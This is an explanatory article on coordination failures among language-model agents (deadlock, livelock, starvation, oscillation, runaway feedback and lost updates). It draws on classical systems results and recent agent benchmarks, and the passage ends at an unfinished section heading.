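# Livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback among interacting language model agents

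## What are livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback?

Livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback are failures of systems whose parts respond to one another. In a livelock, every part stays active but the work does not advance. In an oscillation, some quantity swings back and forth and never settles. In runaway feedback, each response provokes a larger one until some limit stops it. Operating systems, warehouse robots, heating systems, online shops and, more recently, teams of language models have all had at least one of these failures.

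An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads its surroundings, decides on a step, and acts through a tool or a message. Shared state is whatever several agents can read and change, such as a file, a budget or a message history. In the running example, two agents, a writer and a reviewer, share one file. The writer drafts a report in the file. The reviewer reads the draft, leaves comments, and sometimes corrects a sentence itself. The job ends when the reviewer marks the file as approved. Neither agent sees the other's reasoning, so each learns about the other only from comments and changes in the file. The deadlock example adds a second file.

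### Five ways for two agents to fail

In a *deadlock* each agent waits for something another agent holds. Suppose an agent must lock a file before changing it. The writer has locked the report and needs a second file of figures, which the reviewer has locked while waiting for the report. Neither releases its lock, so neither can continue. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, restates the four conditions that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971: agents claim exclusive use of what they need, they keep what they have while waiting for more, nobody can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. A deadlock needs all four, so a supervisor that can take locks away prevents it.

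In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress. The reviewer objects to a paragraph, the writer rewrites it, the reviewer finds a new fault in the new wording, and after forty versions the file still lacks approval. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that reach for the same shelf. Each retreats to let the other pass, then both return and meet again.

*Starvation* occurs when one agent can't make progress while others do. Suppose the writer saves every few seconds, and the file system rejects any save that starts from an out-of-date copy. The reviewer reads slowly, so its copy is always out of date by the time it has a correction ready. The writer keeps adding to the draft, but the file system rejects every correction.

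*Oscillation* is a back-and-forth swing that does not settle. For example, a reviewer agent finds an introduction too long, so a writer agent cuts it. The reviewer then finds it too thin, and the writer puts the text back. Müller treats such cycles as one kind of livelock but points out that not every livelock is a cycle, since agents can dodge each other indefinitely without returning to an earlier position. Outside robotics, "oscillation" also covers swings that do not stop the work. A room's temperature can swing two degrees around its target, for instance, and the room remains usable.

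In *runaway feedback*, each round is bigger than the one before. For example, the reviewer comments on every new passage, and the writer answers every comment with another passage.

An observer with access to the agents' activity log and the file's version history could start from these signs:

| Failure | In the activity log | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Waiting, or the same request for a lock over and over | No change |
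| Livelock | Steady edits and comments from both agents | Changes, but approval comes no nearer |
| Starvation | One agent's saves succeed, the other's keep failing | Advances without one agent's contribution |
| Oscillation | Edits that undo earlier edits | Returns to earlier versions or lengths |
| Runaway feedback | More edits, comments or spending each round | Grows until a limit stops it |

Deadlock, livelock and useful work can be hard to tell apart from activity alone. Ho, Smith and Hand (2005), in *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress*, observe that deadlocked programs are often still running, stuck in the code that tries to obtain the lock. Similarly, an agent that asks once a minute whether a file is free will keep adding entries to a log while it waits. The first five rounds of a livelock also look the same as the first five rounds of a thorough review. The observer has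 to know what the agents are supposed to achieve to tell these cases apart, which is why Ho and colleagues call forward progress "inherently domain-specific".

They also complain that computer scientists have used "livelock" for starvation, for infinite loops, and for any failure to make progress. This loose usage continues in work on language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) flags a livelock when a model's tool calls repeat, even if only one agent is involved. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which several agents claim shared resources at once, uses "deadlock" only for the classical circular wait. Rates of "livelock" or "deadlock" from different studies may therefore refer to quite different events.

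### Safety and liveness

Most rules for software forbid something, such as two agents writing to the file at the same moment or any agent deleting the figures. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the reviewer approving the file.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state) and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness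 property. For example, "the agents deliver a correct report" combines the safety property "they never approve an incorrect report" with the liveness property "they eventually approve a report".

A livelock violates liveness but not safety. After 500 drafts the two agents have done nothing irreparable, because the reviewer could still approve draft 501. A monitor that checks only prohibitions will therefore never find a violation. Deadlock is easier to detect this way. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because one can point to the step at which the deadlock began. They class freedom from starvation as a liveness property.

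Agents can obey every prohibition they are given and still make no progress. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes sales agents under fixed rules, one of which forbids them to follow external links. The other party won't proceed unless the agents take a forbidden action, such as clicking a link. The agents politely decline, the other party asks again, and the conversation gets longer without progress. The paper calls this a "compliance deadlock", but by the definitions above it is a livelock, because both sides keep acting.

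To prove that a livelock cannot happen, one finds a quantity, called a progress measure, that must keep moving in one direction and cannot do so forever. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness rest on this idea, which mathematicians call well-foundedness. For example, if a file under review has twelve open comments, each round closes at least one, and nobody may add any, the review ends within twelve rounds. If the reviewer may add comments, this proof no longer holds.

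Engineers tend to replace the liveness property with a stricter one that has a deadline. Ho and colleagues give the example of a server that must answer every request within ten seconds. This is a safety property, because a timer can detect a violation as soon as ten seconds pass without an answer. However, someone must choose the deadline, and the timer will sometimes flag a system that is only slow.

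### A livelock inside an operating system

One classical livelock can occur on a single computer. When a data packet arrives from the network, the hardware interrupts the processor, which stops its current work to put the packet in a queue. A lower-priority part of the operating system later removes packets from the queue and delivers or forwards them. This works well at low traffic. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1997) explains what goes wrong at high traffic.

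Interrupts always take precedence, so if each arriving packet takes the processor 100 microseconds to handle, 10,000 packets a second use all of its time and nothing of lower priority runs. The queue fills because no program is emptying it, and the processor then spends all its time accepting packets and throwing them away. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this *receive livelock*. They measured it on a router that passed every packet through a filtering program of the kind firewalls use. The router performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded nothing at about 6,000. The machine recovers by itself when traffic falls far enough, whereas a deadlocked machine would stay stuck even with no traffic.

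They changed the order of work so that if the machine had to discard packets, it would do so before spending any effort on them. An interrupt now only wakes a polling routine, and further interrupts stay off until that routine has caught up. The routine carries each packet as far as it will go before taking the next. An early version let the routine accept as many packets as it liked, and throughput again fell almost to zero, because accepting input never finished and the output queue overflowed instead. Limiting the number of packets per turn fixed that. The router with the filtering program also had to stop taking packets in whenever the filter's own queue was full. This ended the livelock and raised the highest rate the router could handle without loss from under 2,000 packets a second to over 2,900.

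Ho and colleagues classify this case as starvation, which is right for the programs that never run. But no packets get through either, so nothing is progressing at the expense of anything else, and livelock seems the better word. The case only loosely fits the idea of parts reacting to one another, since the senders need not react to anything. An agent would be in the router's position if it had to read every incoming comment before writing its next sentence, and comments came in faster than it could read them.

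### Feedback, loop gain and delay

Control engineering has the vocabulary to describe whether the quantities shared by two interacting agents settle down, which is a separate question from whether their work advances. Åström and Murray (2006) use "feedback" for any arrangement in which two or more changing systems influence each other. They warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning about such systems becomes circular, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole.

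*Negative feedback* counteracts a change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. *Positive feedback* pushes a change further in the same direction. The outcome depends on the *loop gain*, the factor by which a small change has grown or shrunk after one trip round the loop.

Negative feedback can cause oscillation even when the feedback is accurate, if the response to it is too strong. For example, a reviewer tells a writer that a 1,200-word draft is 200 words over its target of 1,000. The writer corrects by one and a half times the error, cutting 300 words and leaving the draft 100 short. Further corrections by the same factor leave it 50 over, then 25 short. Each correction multiplies the error by −0.5, so the error changes sign and halves. If the writer corrects by twice the error, the draft alternates between 1,200 and 800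 words indefinitely. If the writer corrects by two and a half times the error, the swings grow, and the draft goes from 1,200 words to 700, then 1,450, then 325.

The loop has positive feedback if the reviewer leaves one comment for every 100 words of new text and the writer answers each comment with 80 new words. A first draft of 1,000 words draws ten comments, which produce 800 words, which draw eight comments and produce 640. The additions shrink by a factor of 0.8 each round, and the report levels off at 5,000 words. If the writer answers each comment with 150 words instead, the factor is 1.5, and the tenth round of answers alone adds more than 57,000 words. Positive feedback runs away only when this factor, the loop gain, exceeds one, and a small change in one agent's habits can be enough to raise it above one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback* gives the same condition for its own example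 system, which is stable only if the combined gain round the loop stays below one. Programs that repeat failed requests to an overloaded server can create a loop of this kind.

*Delay* is the time, or the number of steps, between a change and an agent's reaction to it. Donella Meadows describes its effect in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*. The shower in an old London hotel took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she went from hot to cold and back to hot. The same thing happens to a writing agent that cuts 200 words from a draft, then opens a comment on the earlier version saying it is 200 words too long, and cuts another 200. The target and the size of the correction were right, but the information was out of date. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat allows for delay by switching the heating off shortly before the room reaches the set temperature.

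### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, an unmonitored feedback loop between two booksellers on Amazon, with a loop gain above one, drove up the price of a textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print, and found used copies starting at $35.54 and two new copies starting at $1,730,045.91.

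Eisen reloaded the page over the following days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it would then have had to buy the book from someone else, so it needed a margin.

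One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so a price of 100 reaches 850 after nine rounds and 1,078 after ten. Applying the two rules in turn to profnath's price of $1,730,045.91 gives a bordeebook price two rounds later that is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 Eisen recorded. Eight more rounds bring it to about $23.7 million, where bordeebook's price peaked on April 18. Eisen writes that somebody "ultimately noticed", and on April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

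This case is a useful baseline because the sellers' programs followed fixed rules and used no language model. Prices spiralled without any misunderstanding or malfunction, and neither program contained an instruction to raise prices indefinitely. If bordeebook's factor had been below 1.0017, the product of the two factors would have been less than one and both prices would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could have found the fault by testing its own program against a rival with a fixed price, because the prices grew only when the two programs responded to each other. The cycle ran only once a day, but the price still reached $23 million before a person intervened. Even a rough upper limit on textbook prices would have stopped the rise weeks earlier.

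### How far agent teams resemble distributed systems

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the theory behind the packet and book-price examples also applies to teams of language models. A distributed system is a set of computers that work on a common task by exchanging messages, and the paper names four properties that agent teams share with such systems.

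- Independence: each agent has its own local context and sees only part of the task and the team, just as a computer in a network has its own memory and no view of the whole.
- Communication: agents coordinate by sending messages.
- Concurrency: several agents work at once, so they may act on stale information or overwrite each other.
- Fallibility: agents stall, invent facts or return wrong results, much as computers crash or fall out of step.

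They tested the comparison on teams of one to five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all since superseded. Each team had twenty small programming tasks. The researchers assigned the tasks beforehand in one experiment and let the agents discuss and choose them in the other. Amdahl's law, a standard result in distributed computing, limits the gain from extra workers. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* workers can finish at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast as one. Five workers can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast when nine tenths of the work is parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast when a fifth is. The agent teams' gains followed the same order, with the largest on the parallel tasks and almost none on the serial ones.

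Self-organised teams did worse than teams with assigned tasks. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, against 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks, and their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4. They also had more *idle rounds*, in which agents sent messages and used tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) but completed nothing. Some agents were trying to do the same task, and others were discussing what to do next. The round after an idle one may bring results, but if the idle rounds never stop, the team is in a livelock. Self-organisation did have one advantage that the theory predicts. Faster agents could pick up work from slow ones, so the median wait for the slowest agent fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds.

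This is decent evidence that the classical account of coordination overhead applies to agents, at least for small coding tasks with dependencies fixed in advance. It is weaker evidence about the classical remedies, many of which rely on assumptions that agents do not meet.

The plainest difference between agents and Mogul and Ramakrishnan's computers is how long each step takes. Those computers could respond to an interrupt in tens of microseconds, while an agent takes seconds to answer a message and can take hours to run a long job. A shared file can change a great deal during one such step, so agents routinely react to outdated information. A rule such as "raise the alarm after a thousand rounds without progress" is sensible for a processor, but with agents it might not fire for weeks.

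Each step also costs money. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with assigned work on serial tasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not. Unlike a livelocked processor, which wastes electricity, livelocked agents add to a bill with every exchange, and whoever pays it will quite often be the first to notice the problem.

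If two deterministic programs return to the same complete joint state, they will repeat the same cycle forever. A language model may respond differently when given the same file twice, so a repeated state among agents is a warning sign of an endless cycle but doesn't prove one. Random variation may break the cycle on the next round, or start one in a team that passed every test.

The last difference is that agents may not follow the protocol, the agreed rules for who does what when. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that agents communicate in natural language, which leaves room for interpretation, and that their failures can be "semantic and probabilistic", whereas classical models often assume well-defined failures. A confused agent is harder to detect than a crashed computer because it keeps sending fluent messages instead of going silent, and may even report the job as done. Proofs about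 locks and turn-taking assume that every participant follows the rules. The file system can enforce those rules by refusing the writer's save while the reviewer holds the lock. If the only safeguard is an instruction asking the writer to wait, the proof covers only the runs in which the writer complies.

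## Why do identical agents block one another when they act at the same time?

The standard example of this failure is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965 as an exam question about computers competing for tape drives. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, can pick up only one at a time, and puts both down after eating. The forks stand for resources that only one agent can use at a time, and eating stands for any job that needs two of them at once.

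Suppose all five philosophers follow the same rule: take the left fork, take the right fork, eat, put both down. If they start together, each takes the left fork, which leaves none on the table. Each then reaches for the right fork, finds that the neighbour has it, and waits. No philosopher will put down a fork before eating, and none can eat with only one, so they are deadlocked.

Telling the philosophers to give up after a while does not help if they all give up together. If all five put their left forks down after a minute and start again, they pick the forks up at the same moment too, and the deadlock becomes a livelock.

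### Symmetry and how to break it

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no deterministic rule solves the dining philosophers problem if the philosophers are identical. Their philosophers run the same program, start in the same state, and have no coordinator or central memory. In the proof, a scheduler lets each philosopher make one small move per round. If all the philosophers are in the same state when a round begins, they are in the same state when it ends, because each has the same program and the same view of the table. No philosopher ever eats, because if one were eating at the end of a round, all five would be, and they would need ten forks when there are only five.

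The proof holds however clever the program is, so better reasoning can't stop the philosophers from blocking one another as long as they all reason alike and nothing tells them apart.

Random choice can stop identical agents from blocking one another forever. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution to the dining philosophers problem, a hungry philosopher picks left or right at random, waits for that fork, takes it, and checks the other one. If the second fork is free, the philosopher eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork down and picks again at random. Eventually two neighbours both choose the fork that they don't share, which gives one of them a good chance of eating. Lehmann and Rabin proved that, with probability one, somebody always eats eventually, even if an adversary who has seen every past random choice decides who moves next. The proof also rules out livelock, because they define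 deadlock to include any run in which someone is hungry and nobody ever eats again.

The guarantee covers only the table as a whole, so an adversary can still starve every philosopher but one. Lehmann and Rabin's remedy is a "courteous" version, in which philosophers signal their hunger and leave a fork alone if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and has gone longer without eating.

The other classical solution is to acquire resources in a fixed order. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and each philosopher takes the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four philosophers start with the same hand as before, but the one between forks 5 and 1 now competes with a neighbour for fork 1. One of these two has to wait without a fork, and fork 5 stays on the table, so the philosopher who already has fork 4 can take it and eat. Waiting can't form a circle, because a philosopher holding one fork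 only ever waits for a higher-numbered one. The rule requires everyone to agree on the numbering and know in advance what they will need, and a slow philosopher can still starve.

### Why a model's randomness is not enough

A language model picks each token at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely ones. This randomness looks like the free choice that Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers needed.

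In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. If both chose the same target, neither got it. When the copies received identical descriptions of themselves, they finished one episode in 150 at temperature 0, and only 12.7% at temperature 0.7 and 11.3% at temperature 1. Two programs that picked uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish about 98% of the time, so the copies must have kept choosing the same few targets.

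Naming the copies A0 and A1 raised success at temperature 0 to 92.7%, and naming them "leader" and "follower" raised it to 100%. These agents also had instructions to divide the work and do the part that matched their role. Because labels break the symmetry only if the agents use them, agents with the leader and follower labels but an ordinary reasoning prompt finished only 40.7% of episodes at temperature 0.7.

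Yuan and colleagues also showed the two ordinary agents the same targets in opposite orders. Success rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, presumably because each agent chose the first target on its own list. On a task in which both agents had to choose the same target, the same change cut success from 96.7% to zero. A designer therefore has to know which kind of task the agents face before making them different.

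Some models may find a tie-breaker on their own. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model against each other in one-off games, without messages. In games that reward choosing different actions, several open-weight models (models anyone can download) scored close to the worst possible result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome and 0 is a standard benchmark for uncoordinated play. The prompts called the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and these labels may have served as the tie-breaker.

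### The philosophers as language models

Najmul Hasan and Prashanth BusiReddyGari built *DPBench* to test language models on Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. On each step, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it has, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the software then puts them back. If two agents grab the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An episode lasts up to 30 steps, and every agent is a copy of the same model run at temperature 0.7.

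In simultaneous mode, all the agents decide from the same snapshot of the table. In sequential mode, they decide one at a time, and each sees what the earlier ones did. With five agents and no messages, the shares of episodes that ended in deadlock were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
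| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice of action | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

Four of the five models did clearly worse than random play when they acted at the same time. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps heavily with random play's, so 20 episodes are too few to tell the two apart. Random players have an advantage because they often put a fork down for no reason.

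In one transcript from a three-agent table, three copies of GPT-5.2 each saw two free forks and decided to take the right one first, reasoning that a consistent order helps. This rule causes the deadlock because it misapplies the classical solution, which orders the forks themselves so that at least one agent takes its left fork first.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All of these runs were in simultaneous mode.

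| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.27 |
| Prompt: predict what the neighbours will do | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
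| Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| Prompt: even numbers start right, odd numbers left | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
| Ten agents in place of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

A single round of messages failed because each message reached the neighbours a step late, after the sender had already acted. The single round seems to have made things worse for two other models, with deadlock rising from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 76.7% to 93.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2's agents also did what they had announced only 29% of the time. With three rounds, agents could learn a neighbour's plan and change their own before anyone picked up a fork, but this required four to five times as many model calls.

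One round of messages can be enough in principle if the agents send different messages. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), which is not about language models, describes a scheme in which each agent draws a random string of bits and shares it. As long as the strings differ, sorting them gives every agent a distinct rank. The philosophers in *DPBench* instead exchanged plans, which tend to be the same for identical agents.

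The last two prompts in the table correspond to the classical solutions. "Sometimes wait" is a loose form of random choice, and the even-odd rule serves the same purpose as numbering the forks. Gemini followed the even-odd rule so exactly that all 20 episodes produced 22 meals each, though some agents got more meals than others. Because these prompts tell the agents the solution, the result shows that Gemini can carry out a good protocol, but not whether it can find one.

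Group size matters partly because a deadlock requires every agent at the table to hold exactly one fork, which becomes less likely as the table grows. With three agents, even random play deadlocked about 60% of the time. But Gemini's agents did benefit from the larger table, where each ate nearly four times as often as at the table for five.

### How much the benchmark shows

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the deadlocks come from the protocol around the model rather than the model's lack of ability. This is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a fall from 90% to 0% is far larger than the uncertainty in 20 episodes. But no other model received the new prompts or the extra rounds of messages. The choice of model also matters, since models under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90%.

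The benchmark defines deadlock as a circular wait, but an appendix says that Hasan and BusiReddyGari also counted episodes that ran out of time without progress. This explains at least part of Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate in sequential mode, which should have been easier for it. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini. In the episodes that ran out of time, its agents alternated between waiting and futile grabs, and no agent ever got two forks or released one. Such a standoff is closer to mutual yielding than to a circular wait, and a lock manager that looks for circular waits would not detect it.

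The time-out rule doesn't fit the published figures well either. Random play in sequential mode averaged about 1.4 meals per 30-step episode, so it must often have gone long stretches without a meal, yet its deadlock rate is zero. Claude's agents ate at least as much per step as Gemini's, which had no deadlocks in that mode. The 60% figure is best read as a sign of excessive waiting, with an unknown number of real deadlocks mixed in.

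### Newer models at the same table

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) later tested newer models with a stricter definition of deadlock, which counts only the full circular wait. Each model played 30 episodes, in which five agents took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53% and the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B in 87%.

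So agents can still deadlock when they take turns. Suppose four of five agents at a table have each taken their left fork. The fifth sees that its left fork is free and that a neighbour holds the right one. Taking the free fork looks harmless, but it leaves every agent waiting for a neighbour, and the fifth agent can't see enough of the table to know this. GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks in *DPBench*'s sequential mode, while the later GPT-5.4 deadlocked in half of its sequential episodes. The two set-ups differ in their prompts and in how agents eat, so we can't tell from these figures whether models are getting better or worse at avoiding deadlock.

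Many agents did not eat even in the best results. Picking up two forks and eating takes three turns, and each agent had five turns, so an episode could produce at most five meals. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 2.6 meals and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.4. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but never ate. It still earned a higher overall score than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because avoiding deadlock earned a full point and meals earned at most half a point. In a smaller test, another model got a perfect score because the software could not parse any of its actions, so no agent ever picked up a fork.

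Language models can prevent deadlock when asked to design a protocol. In *TraceFix* (2026), a model designing one for seven dining philosophers came up with ordered acquisition on its first attempt. A designer sees the whole table and can give each philosopher a rule, while an agent playing one philosopher chooses only its own next move. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's later experiment, GPT-5.4's agents deadlocked in 16 of 30 episodes, even though the prompt warned about deadlock and told each agent the numbers of both its forks, which is all the information the ordering rule needs.

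## What happens when agents change the same files and records at once?

When two agents edit the same file at once, one can overwrite the other's work. Suppose the writer and the reviewer from the running example both open version 7 of the report. The writer adds a paragraph and saves version 8. The reviewer corrects a sentence in its copy of version 7 and saves the whole copy as version 9. The writer's paragraph is now missing, and neither agent gets an error message. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. The two standard ways to prevent it are locking and optimistic concurrency control, and agents can lose a lot of time to either.

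### Locking and optimistic control

Under *locking*, an agent must obtain the file's lock before it starts work and hold it until it has saved its changes. The writer takes the lock, reads version 7, spends four minutes on its paragraph, saves version 8 and releases the lock. The reviewer, which asked for the lock after one minute, now gets it, reads version 8 and makes its correction. Neither edit is lost, but the reviewer has waited three minutes, even if its correction was on a different page. Database programs typically hold locks for milliseconds, so their queues stay short, but agents hold them while a model generates text. If ten agents each need the file for four minutes, the last one waits 36 minutes to start.

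Many systems therefore offer two kinds of lock. Any number of agents can hold a read lock on a file at once, but a write lock excludes all other agents. This arrangement can also cause deadlock. Suppose both agents take a read lock on the report and then both decide to change it. Neither can get a write lock until the other releases its read lock, and neither will release its read lock until it has made its change.

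*Optimistic concurrency control* lets both agents work without locks. Both read version 7 and start work. The writer finishes first, and the file system checks that the file is still at version 7 before accepting the change as version 8. It then rejects the reviewer's correction, which was based on version 7. The reviewer must read version 8, redo the correction and submit it again. If the writer has saved version 9 by then, the file system will reject the correction again.

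Only a successful save changes the version number, so a rejection under this scheme means that another agent has saved. Some agent therefore always succeeds, although a slow one can starve if its saves keep being rejected. Systems that cancel an agent's work at the first sign of conflict, before any agent has saved, lack this guarantee. Accepted saves also don't guarantee progress, since the file system will accept every edit even if the writer and the reviewer keep undoing each other's wording.

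*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) extends the version check to files that an agent has read but not changed. In Khan's example, several agents are repairing a fault in the web framework Django. One switches the shared description of the database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing code for PostgreSQL. S-Bus logs which version of each file an agent has fetched, so it can reject the PostgreSQL code and make those two agents read the new description.

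In one test, four agents each designed one part of a data pipeline. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on outdated information, compared with none of 638 when it was on. Each run had about sixteen successful saves and fifteen rejections, and every agent recovered by reading again and retrying. In a heavier test, Khan found no corrupted records among 472,750 attempts to save, but 427,308 (90%) ended in a conflict, which shows how much effort a safe system can waste.

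### How many tries does a rejected agent need?

Let *c* be the conflict rate, the probability that an attempt to save is rejected. If attempts are independent, the first *K* all fail with probability *c*^*K*, so the agent succeeds within *K* tries with probability 1 − *c*^*K*.

Khan measured a conflict rate of 0.856 when sixteen agents wrote to one shared record. S-Bus allows five tries by default, so an agent's chance of a successful write is 1 − 0.856^5, or about 54%. The paper prints 47%, which is close to the 46% chance of failure. An agent needs 20 tries to reach a 95% chance of success (Khan gives 19, which yields 94.8%). If each try takes three minutes of model time, 20 tries take an hour. Khan notes that any limit on tries rules out endless starvation, but an agent that reaches the limit gives up without getting its work into the record.

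The formula overestimates the chance of success when conflicts come in bursts. Suppose a record spends half its time in busy spells, when 99% of attempts fail, and half in quieter ones, when 72.2% fail, so that the average is still 85.6%. If all of an agent's attempts fall within the same spell, its chance of success in 20 tries is only 59%, because an agent caught in a busy spell usually fails all 20. Agents are prone to such bursts because those that start similar tasks together also tend to finish together. Khan advises at least doubling the number of tries when conflicts cluster. In this example, 40 tries would still succeed only two thirds of the time. Waiting for the busy spell to pass, which is the idea behind backoff, would help more.

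Another option is to reject fewer actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied sixteen operations agents carry out on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or approving a set of data for use. A record's version number goes up whether somebody revokes an approval or adds an audit note. An ordinary version check blocked 80% of the actions that remained safe after a change. A check of the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether the data had passed validation, blocked none of them.

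If half of the conflicts in Khan's example were harmless and the system could recognise them, the conflict rate would fall to 0.428 and an agent would need four tries instead of 20 for a 95% chance of success. But somebody has to write down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and all five got past the check.

They also found a weakness in version checks that rely on the agent to report which version it read. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini misreported the version number it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, and an unsafe change went through. No unsafe change got through in the same tests when the software recorded the version itself.

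### Two ways to guarantee progress

More retries make success more likely but don't guarantee it. Databases can guarantee it by giving priority to the oldest transaction. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect together. Emory University's *Preventing deadlock with timestamps* describes the *wound-wait* rule. Each transaction gets a timestamp when it starts. If an older transaction needs a lock that a younger one holds, it cancels the younger one and takes the lock. If a younger transaction needs a lock that an older one holds, it waits. Under the *wait-die* rule, also in Emory's course notes, an older transaction waits for a lock that a younger one holds, while a younger transaction that needs an older one's lock cancels itself.

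Like numbering the philosophers' forks, both rules prevent deadlock by making all waiting go in one direction. Under wound-wait, a transaction only ever waits for an older one. Both rules also prevent starvation, provided that a cancelled transaction keeps its original timestamp when it restarts. According to Emory University, it will then eventually be the oldest in the system, and no other transaction can cancel it.

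An agent team can use the same rule if restarted agents keep their original start times. Many systems restart a failed agent as a new session, and if that session gets a new timestamp, a slow agent can go back to the end of the queue indefinitely. The rule also assumes that the oldest agent will finish once nothing blocks it. An agent stuck on its own task would keep its priority and hold up all the others, so agents also need a time limit.

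Letting only one participant make proposals provides a different guarantee. The standard example is Paxos, a method by which a group of computers agrees on a single value even if some of them crash. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) divides the work between proposers, which put values forward, and acceptors, which vote on them. A proposer picks a number and asks a majority of the acceptors to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Once they promise, it asks them to accept its value.

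Two proposers can keep blocking each other's proposals. Proposer A collects promises for number 1. Before A can ask for acceptance, proposer B collects promises for number 2, so the acceptors have to ignore A's request. A starts again with number 3 and collects its promises just before B asks for acceptance. B moves on to number 4, and so on. The blog post *making paxos face facts* (2016) calls this a livelock and notes that it can happen without a crash or a lost message. The group never reaches agreement, though safety still holds because it never agrees on two different values.

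Lamport's remedy is a "distinguished proposer", the only one that may issue proposals. The group still has to choose this leader, and he notes that a reliable election must use either randomness or real time, such as a time-out. If the election mistakenly produces two leaders, they may cancel each other's proposals again, but they can't make the group agree on two different values.

The equivalent for the writer and the reviewer is to let only the writer edit the file while the reviewer sends comments, which stops them from overwriting each other's changes. But the reviewer can still object to every new version, so the report may never be approved.

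### Cursor's twenty agents

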